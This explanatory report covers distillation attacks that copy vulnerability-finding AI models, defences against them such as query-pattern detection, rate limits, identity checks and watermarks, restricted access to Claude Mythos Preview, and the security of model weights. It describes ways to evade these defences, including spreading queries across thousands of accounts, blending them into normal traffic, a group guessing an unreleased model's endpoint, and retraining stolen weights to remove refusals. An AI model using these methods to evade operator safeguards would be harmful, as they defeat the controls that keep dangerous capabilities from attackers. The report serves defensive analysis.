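Two later studies trained small models to find vulnerabilities using a larger model's written reasoning. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, as the teacher. Its dataset had more than 18,000 samples in five programming languages. For each function, the teacher wrote one explanation supporting the correct label and another arguing for the wrong one. The researchers then trained smaller models, called students, to prefer the correct explanation.

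For `save_name`, the correct explanation would identify the `strcpy` line and describe how a long name overruns the buffer and what an attacker could do with the overflow. The wrong one would give reasons why the function was supposedly safe.

The table compares F1 scores, as percentages, for the teacher and a student with 1.5 billion weights. The teacher's score is its best across four ways of asking the question.

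| Language | Teacher | Student trained on labels only | Student trained on the teacher's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 74.1 | 73.9 | 88.9 |
| JavaScript | 66.9 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Java | 72.0 | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| Python | 69.4 | 72.6 | 79.4 |
| C | 66.7 | 73.9 | 76.8 |

The student did better than its teacher in every language, but it did not learn everything from the teacher. When the teacher wrote the explanations, its prompt included the correct label and, for vulnerable functions, a public description of the flaw, but the teacher was tested without either. A student trained only on the labels also beat the teacher in three of the five languages. The teacher's reasoning added 3 to 15 points, though the largest gain, in C#, comes from a test with only about 23 vulnerable functions.

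These tests used roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. When Weyssow and colleagues used ten safe Java functions for every vulnerable one, the student's F1 score fell to 39%. If the student still caught 92% of the flaws, as it did in the balanced test, about three in four of its warnings were false. That many false warnings would be tiresome for a defender, but an attacker could test them one by one and stop at the first real flaw.

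Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, went further and used their student to search real projects for flaws. The student had 7 billion weights and learned from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The training collection contained about 13,000 code samples. The researchers asked each teacher about each sample eight times and kept only reasoning that led to the correct answer. When all the attempts failed, they added written advice about that kind of flaw and tried again, which produced about 30% more usable examples.

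According to Nie and colleagues, the student outperformed both teachers and two commercial models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its exact performance is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent, with an F1 score of 0.74 for C in one and 0.60 for C and C++ in another. As part of an agent, it also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the latest versions of five popular projects. A small model can therefore learn to find flaws well enough to matter in practice.

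But neither study shows how much an attacker could take from a closed model that is much better than any public one. All three main teacher models have published weights, so the researchers didn't have to get past an operator's defences to use them. The student models also learned from public vulnerability records, which helped the researchers choose or produce correct explanations. An attacker could use the same records to check a closed model's answers, but not for undocumented kinds of flaw.

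### Why an agent's work is harder to copy

A verdict on `save_name` depends on a short text, and whoever collects the verdict can check it against a known label. An agent searching a whole project makes many choices, each depending on what its tools returned earlier. A copy of the agent that makes one unusual choice may reach a situation its training examples never covered. If the copy chose correctly 95% of the time at each step and could not recover from a mistake, it would complete 77% of 5-step tasks but only 8% of 50-step tasks. Real agents can often correct themselves, so the drop should be smaller.

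Long sessions also make poorer training examples, because a correct final report does not show which of the 50 steps were useful. Each session costs far more than a single answer.

Nie and colleagues needed separate training for agent work. They recorded o3 as it examined functions in six projects and looked up other functions it needed. They kept the sessions that ended in a correct verdict. The student model learned to reproduce o3's reasoning and tool calls, but it still missed some flaws in the web server Nginx that involved widely separated functions. Both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found such flaws even without seeing the relevant code, apparently by relying on prior knowledge of how Nginx works. A small student model would have trouble learning such broad knowledge from a limited set of sessions.

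Adversaries could still copy agent skills. When the tools run on a customer's computer, the customer can record every request the model makes and every result it receives.

### Anthropic's reports of large-scale copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities to improve their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

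The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for each company. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which also targeted reasoning, computer use and image analysis. DeepSeek had at least 150,000, which targeted reasoning, grading answers against set criteria and rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit censors. Anthropic does not list vulnerability finding among the targets, but an agent that searches for flaws needs the same coding and tool skills. Anthropic also warned that copies were unlikely to keep the safeguards that make Claude refuse dangerous requests.

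DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but making a specialised copy may not require a larger one. If Nie and colleagues gave all 13,000 of their samples to both teacher models eight times, they collected about 207,000 answers, slightly more than 1% of the 16 million.

The evidence for these accusations comes mainly from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the company identified those responsible from network addresses, technical details of the requests and reports from industry partners. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions on China. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees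 had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs. This supports the general pattern, but it is OpenAI's claim about its own models and does not confirm what happened to Claude.

US agencies have since made similar accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory alleged that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the developers of those models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", and EconoTimes quotes no reply from the accused companies.

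In its September report, Anthropic described much larger campaigns. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026 and more than 23 million to Moonshot. If these figures are right, Anthropic's public accusations and early defences did not stop the copying.

### Recognising a copier from their queries

As an alternative to PRADA, *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) proposes spotting copiers by measuring how hard a user's queries are for the model. The paper tests this on image classifiers, but the method would also fit a vulnerability predictor.

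The developers save versions of the classifier at intervals during training. An input's hardness is the number of the first version whose label matches that of every later one. Suppose a vulnerability predictor has five saved versions, numbered 0 to 4:

| | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `save_name` | safe | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | 1 |
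| Another function | safe | vulnerable | safe | vulnerable | vulnerable | 3 |

Ordinary users mostly send inputs that resemble the training data, and many of these are easy. The attackers in the experiment lacked such data, so they sent artificial images or images from other collections, few of which were easy. HODA counts how many of a user's queries fall at each level of hardness and flags the user if the counts differ too much from normal use. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues say that 100 queries are enough for HODA to achieve a high success rate in detecting the attacks they tested.

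An attacker who uses many accounts can stay below that number. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 207,000 queries come to about nine per account. The operator would have to identify which accounts belong together and judge their queries as a group. Anthropic has built tools to look for coordinated activity, but The Hacker News reports that one reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed copying queries with unrelated customers' requests.

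Mixing a copier's queries with normal ones weakens the signal. Suppose 60% of normal queries are easy, compared with 10% of a copier's. If the copier's queries make up a fifth of the network's traffic, 50% of the total will be easy, which is much closer to normal.

Like PRADA, HODA could miss natural-looking queries, and anyone can download real source code to send as queries. Real customers' questions would be even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because ordinary people wrote them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented its replies as their own.

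Honest users of a flaw-finding model may be mistaken for copiers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes the copiers' prompts as numerous, repetitive and focused on particular skills. A company that checks its whole codebase one function at a time would produce similar traffic. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 honest users would interrupt the work of 1,000 people. Grouping accounts by network address could also penalise colleagues or students who share a connection.

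### Limiting queries and checking identities

A query limit works well against someone with a single account. At 100 queries a day per account, collecting 207,000 answers would take more than five and a half years with one account but less than a day with 24,000. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a copier can learn something useful about a narrow task from a single day's allowance.

The same limit would seriously hinder defenders. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests, the agent had to examine 3,347 functions in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. At one query per function, that would take 34 days. An operator could give some customers a higher limit, but it would have to know who they are.

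Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, so they make query limits more effective. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts. It is unknown how many copiers this stopped. Anthropic had found that when it banned one account, another took its place. Stricter checks would at least make each replacement harder to set up.

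A copier can avoid the check by using someone else's account. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions stolen payment cards and access keys, and says that copiers bought records of users' conversations from resellers. It is a weak source because it only briefly summarizes a news report. When copiers buy records, a genuine customer may have passed every check before the copier obtained the answers.

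Honest users lose some privacy and may have to wait for approval. Independent security researchers and students could find it particularly hard to prove their work is legitimate if they have no employer to vouch for them. An operator that admits only vetted organisations would exclude many of them.

### Returning less reasoning

Operators can also reveal less information in each answer. In Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' experiments, attackers used 50,000 queries to copy image classifiers. With ten categories of image, the best attacks produced copies that were 79% to 80% accurate when the service returned a probability for every category, and 67% to 71% accurate when it returned only labels. With 100 categories, the copies were 51% to 60% accurate with probabilities and 23% to 33% accurate with only labels.

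For a language model, the equivalent of a bare label is a conclusion without the full reasoning. Nie and colleagues trained a second student on correct answers alone. It did better on the Python test as a whole, with an F1 score of 0.80 against 0.72 for the student trained on reasoning. But on types of flaw absent from its training, it scored only 0.50, while the student trained on reasoning still scored 0.72. The gap was smaller in C, at 0.68 against 0.78. Withholding the reasoning may therefore protect the part of the skill that carries over to unfamiliar flaws, which is the most valuable part to an attacker.

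Opening more accounts doesn't help a copier here, because every account receives the same shortened answers. The copier has to get the model to reveal more. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

In an October update reported by EconoTimes, Anthropic said early results showed that its safeguards cut both the data copiers could collect and the reasoning they extracted by 90% to 99%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure how good the copies were. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still have about 1.5 million, several times as many as Nie and colleagues probably collected.

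It is hard to restrict explanations without hurting honest users, because a developer needs an explanation to check a report of a flaw. Even a short explanation might help someone copy the model's skill. Nie and colleagues had a teacher model shorten its own reasoning, and extra training on these summaries improved their student model's performance. The student had already learned from the full reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much a model would learn from summaries alone.

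Anthropic's measures had other drawbacks. The company said that some developers had to update their software and that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. For a company that sends a million requests, that could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. In late September, Anthropic also resumed charging for certain blocked requests.

### Watermarking answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. The pattern may pass into a copy of the model and help the owner prove where the copy's skill came from, but it does not prevent copying. Li and colleagues describe methods that slightly change how often a model uses certain synonyms, so the owner can later test a suspect model for the same preference.

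Suppose a model normally uses two equivalent wordings equally often, and its owner makes it use the first 60% of the time. If a suspect model then uses the first wording in 600 of 1,000 answers, that would be very strong evidence of copying, because chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. If the copier had mixed in an equal amount of unmarked training data, the count might fall to 550, which is still about three standard deviations above chance but easier to dispute.

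Spreading the queries over many accounts does not remove the watermark as long as every account receives the same pattern, but rewriting the answers might. Nie and colleagues had a model summarise their training examples to make the student more concise, and the same step could also erase a watermark that relies on a preference for particular words. Code is harder to watermark than ordinary prose because it offers fewer harmless choices, and a bare label of "vulnerable" or "safe" cannot carry a watermark unless the operator sometimes gives the wrong answer.

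Li and colleagues suggest watermarking as a protection but did not test it on their copies. Honest users might notice slightly odd wording or variable names caused by the watermark. They could also spread the watermark by publishing a model's reports online, where another company might collect them as training data without querying the model. Finding the watermark in that company's model would be weak evidence of deliberate copying.

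The owner also needs to be able to query the suspect model. This is possible if a rival sells access to a copy, but not if an attacker uses one privately to search for flaws.

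## Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of restricted access

An operator can also protect a model's skill by restricting who may use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The evidence is direct because Anthropic and its partners used the model to find flaws in real software.

### Who received the model and why

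At launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They would use the model to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model.

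Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon, and wanted the owners of widely used software to fix as many flaws as possible before then. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts that such models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did, but warns that attackers could gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly.

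Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to write exploits than about its ability to find flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In one test, Carlini and colleagues asked models to write exploits for known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a hijacked page can do, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

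The model also reduces the expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

Anthropic says it did not specifically train Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, developers cannot keep the skill out of a model by removing vulnerability reports from its training data. Removing them would still help limit memorisation. Mythos Preview showed some signs of memorisation when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known Linux flaws, as it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

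### What outside checks found

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites several outside tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its multi-step simulated attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose which results to cite, and Mozilla's comparison involves different versions of the browser and possibly different amounts of effort.

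The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April, expert contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but rated only 62.4% as high or critical.

Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, disagreed with the model more often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both the model and a maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers may know that nobody can reach a flaw in normal use, but some may also play down flaws in their own projects.

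Garrity also describes five findings from Mythos Preview about curl, a widely used program for transferring data that Daniel Stenberg leads. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to compare with the reviewers' 90.6%.

### The reported break-in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

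Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes longer passages from the report that explain how the group gained access. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of the company's models and evaluation software. The group still had to find where Mythos Preview was running, and guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. That format was exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train their models.

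If this account is right, the weak point was authorisation, the check on what a user may do once the system knows who they are. The member's login was genuine, so an identity check would have let them through. A separate permission for Mythos Preview could have kept the group out even if it had the exact address. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would fit with overly broad permissions.

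Anthropic said in a statement carried by Reuters (2026) that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its outside vendors' systems. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had seen no sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm the route or the size of the group.

On 23 April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear when the access ended or whether anyone else had used the same route.

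### Use of the model without its weights

The reports describe people using Mythos Preview through a service, and none mentions them obtaining its weights. Anthropic could end their use by closing an account, but someone who stole the weights could run the model indefinitely.

But an intruder could find many flaws with only brief access. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the run that found it cost less than $50. An intruder who ran a similar search on the first day would keep the results after losing access.

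The intruder could also use the model's answers to train a copy or look for blind spots, if the operator did not notice the many queries this would require. Without the weights, they could not retrain the model to remove its refusals. They also would not automatically see what Glasswing partners had found, because those reports are stored elsewhere.

According to Bloomberg's source, the group did no security work with the model and instead built simple websites, partly to avoid detection. A monitoring system that looks for dangerous requests would have found only web design. Checking each account against a list of permitted users would work better against such a group, because it does not depend on what the users ask. The claim of harmless use comes from someone close to the group, and Anthropic has not published records that would confirm it.

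### A growing list of unrepaired flaws

The flaws Mythos Preview has already found are a second target. Anthropic publishes running totals for its own searches of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) preserved the totals for 22 May in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. "Reported" means Anthropic had privately told the maintainers about a flaw.

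| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch roughly tripled. Not all of these are dangerous. About 63% of the reports in November had gone to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, so some are false alarms. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them.

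In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were recent. Software companies and researchers usually allow 90 days for repairs before publishing a flaw. By November, the reports made before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, only 39% would have been repaired. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must be for later reports. However, Anthropic has since removed duplicate and withdrawn findings from its totals, and these may include some of the original 1,596.

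Many more findings have not reached a maintainer. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, or possible flaws that may not have been checked. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers. If these two groups do not overlap, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent to maintainers. Even if only one in ten of those is a real, unpatched flaw, anyone who stole the list would have about 2,800 such flaws.

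A stolen report would also save the thief most of the work. Anthropic says human review is now the slowest step, and a reviewed report describes a confirmed flaw and how to reproduce it. Anthropic, the six security firms that review findings and the projects that receive them all have copies. The Glasswing partners have their own lists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies only to flaws that Anthropic discovers, so the public totals do not show how many of the partners' findings are still open.

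Reporting faster would let repairs start sooner, but some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches. Waiting is also risky, because other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Attackers could also find these flaws and would have no reason to tell anyone.

### The theft from Mozilla's bug tracker

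In September 2015, Mozilla disclosed that an attacker had stolen private reports from Bugzilla, the system it uses to track bugs in Firefox. The attacker had taken over the account of someone with permission to read security reports. Mozilla believed that the account's owner had used the same password on another website that had been breached.

According to Mozilla, the attacker read about 185 private reports, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those vulnerabilities in the public version of Firefox when the attacker read the reports. The other ten were still open, and three remained open for more than four months afterwards. Mozilla believed the attacker used one flaw from the reports to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

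At the time of the theft, Mozilla had already patched about 81% of the severe flaws, which made most of the severe reports much less useful to the attacker. Only 12% of the flaws on Anthropic's November list were known to be patched. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's list includes minor flaws and Anthropic depends on hundreds of other projects to make the repairs. But they suggest that someone who stole a similar list from Anthropic or its reviewers could find a much larger share of it still usable.

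Mozilla responded by making privileged users change their passwords and adopt two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. It also reduced the number of privileged accounts and what each could do. A company that stores reports of flaws found by AI models could go further by giving each reviewer access only to the reports assigned to them. A stolen password would then expose a few projects instead of hundreds.

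### Proving that a flaw was known

Anthropic wants credit for finding flaws that it cannot yet describe in public, so it uses cryptographic commitments. These let someone keep a document secret now and prove later that they had it at the time.

A commitment relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string called a hash. If m is the report on `save_name` and H is the hash function, Anthropic publishes

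c = H(m)

and keeps m private. After the flaw has been patched, it publishes m. Anyone can then calculate H(m) and check that the result equals c.

The method needs a hash function with two properties. Nobody should be able to work backwards from c to m, or the hash would reveal the flaw. Nobody should be able to find two documents with the same hash either, or Anthropic could commit to one report and later publish another. Cryptographers believe that SHA-3, the family of hash functions Anthropic uses, has both properties.

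A hash can still give away a document that is easy to guess. Suppose the document were only the words "buffer overflow in" followed by a function name. If the program had 10,000 functions, an attacker could hash the sentence with each name and look for a match, which would take a computer less than a second. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not list a random number among the contents of the committed documents, but they do include technical details, reproduction steps, exact times and a separate hash of the test input. An outsider would struggle to guess all of these correctly.

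Before a maintainer receives a report, Anthropic's public list shows only the hash and a date. Once the maintainer has the report, the list adds its status and severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. An attacker who watches the list can therefore see how many serious flaws are open, but not which software contains them.

The commitments prove to outsiders only that a document existed by the time its hash appeared in public. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the hash. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the list only twice by late August, three months apart, so the public proof of a finding could come months after its recorded date.

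A commitment also does not show that the document is correct. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the document could even be empty. A company could publish thousands of hashes and later reveal only the documents that turned out to describe real flaws. Anthropic limits this by keeping every hash on the list and marking the withdrawn ones. In late August, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they cannot tell a false alarm from a corrected report.

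Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 flaws as patched, but its detailed list showed 202 as fixed. The difference may include patched flaws that were still in their disclosure period, although Garrity suspects poor review of the data. Hashes cannot settle this because each one verifies a single document, not the company's totals.

The hashes also don't make the original reports any harder to read for someone who breaks into the system where Anthropic or a reviewer stores them.

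### How publication helps attackers

When a flaw is published, users learn that they need to install the patch, but attackers also learn where to look. In October 2026, attackers reportedly exploited a flaw in Rejetto's file-sharing server within a day of its disclosure. At that speed, a company that installs patches once a week could be open to attack for six days.

Under the usual disclosure rules, if a patch appears within the 90 days, researchers wait about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. For open-source software, though, anyone can compare the patched code with the old version and see what was wrong.

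Language models make this comparison much more useful to attackers. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's CVE number and a reference to the code change that fixed it. The model then wrote working exploits without human help, a task that used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. One exploit, which combined Linux flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

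The 45-day delay therefore offers little protection against attackers with a capable model, because they do not need the written explanation. Automatic updates help more because they shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and advise companies to treat security updates for third-party software as urgent.

Publication is riskier when there is no patch. The 90-day convention allows researchers to publish unpatched flaws once the deadline passes, which pressures slow developers and lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. With thousands of reports going to overloaded volunteers, many deadlines could pass before anyone writes a patch. Enforcing the deadlines would then give attackers a list of unpatched flaws, while delaying publication indefinitely would leave users unaware of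 them.

### Defenders without access

The strongest objection to restricted access is that it keeps a useful tool from most defenders. A small company outside Project Glasswing also has flaws to repair, and may have fewer people to look for them. If attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere, perhaps one with published weights, the company will not have had the head start that the Glasswing partners had. Anthropic answered in May that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse after a general release.

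Anthropic has widened access in stages. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In August, the company added a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to its code-scanning product, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access that block fewer requests than ordinary access does.

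OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it announced in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. Other customers could still use the same model for ordinary programming, but OpenAI restricted their riskier security requests. This approach reaches more defenders than a short list of partners, but it relies more heavily on the filters that separate ordinary work from dangerous work, because many unvetted people can use the model. Anthropic moved closer to this approach with its October programme.

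Every new organisation also adds employees, contractors and accounts that could let someone in. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of giving an outsider access by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of organisations. It is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. Checking applicants more carefully would lower the 1%, but the contractor in Bloomberg's account already had legitimate access to other models. The operator also has to limit what each approved person can reach, and cut off accounts that no longer need access.

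How much other defenders lose depends on what they can do with the models they already have. Tom's Hardware notes that some older models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, though more slowly. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says the numbers differ because the customers were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

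These two numbers cover different software and do not show how serious the flaws were, so they are not a fair test of the models. They do support giving flaw-finding tools to people who can repair the code themselves. A volunteer project that already has more reports than it can handle may benefit more from money or help with writing patches than from access to a stronger model.

An operator could also let more people use a model to find and patch flaws while limiting its help with exploits, which were Anthropic's main concern. But defenders use exploits too, and a filter would have to infer the purpose of a request from its text. A maintainer checking a new patch may ask for an input that makes `save_name` crash, and an attacker may send the same request.

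## Protecting model weights from theft

Restricting who may use a model works only while the operator controls the computers that run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes how thieves might steal the weights and what it would take to stop them. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its evidence about models that find software flaws is indirect, because it covers the most capable general models, whether or not they are used for that purpose.

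### What a thief can do with the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers, without account checks, query limits, request filters, monitoring or noise added to scores. They can also retrain the model to remove the refusals it learned in training. Only measures that limited what the model learned, such as differential privacy or leaving unpatched flaws out of the training data, still work after a theft.

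RAND says that, besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer cannot reverse the theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

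### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 routes that attackers could take, most of which they have already used against other kinds of system.

| Type of attack | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the developer has not patched, or a zero-day |
| Using stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee, guessing a password or finding one exposed |
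| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw or hidden back door in the software that checks permissions |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a badly configured server or a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Attacking machine-learning software, or copying the model through its answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Tapping cables or picking up signals that equipment gives off |
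| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, breaking in or, at the extreme, a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment, software or a vendor the developer relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. Guarding a data centre is little help if a researcher's laptop also holds a copy of the weights, and according to the talk *Security*, AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Some attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

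RAND's experts also scored how feasible each route was for different attackers. They judged eight routes feasible only for the strongest groups, and disagreed considerably about who had access to large numbers of zero-days. Those scores date from 2024, and weaker groups with a model like Mythos Preview might now manage attacks that the experts thought only states could carry out. A thief could also use a stolen flaw-finding model to help break into another developer.

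### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Encrypted weights, multifactor authentication, a log of who accessed the weights, software updates within two weeks |
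| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, security tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, several approvals for any full copy, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
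| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical checks of key hardware |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, two would fail together 1% of the time and four 0.01% of the time. These figures would be too low if the layers shared a component, because one zero-day in a common operating system could defeat several of them at once.

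The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some argued for no more than a few dozen. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a model connected to the internet could not withstand the strongest attackers.

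### Standards and claims since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since turned the top level into a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of published research. The standard would put the model on a network with no outside connections. Within it, separate "weight enclaves" would hold the weights, run only approved software and send out data at a strictly limited rate.

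The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That requires them to start on the buildings and chips now. The draft leaves some hard problems open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Staff could still bring source code to an isolated model to search for flaws, but outside customers could not use the model over the internet. The task force mainly expects such a model to be used for AI research inside a company.

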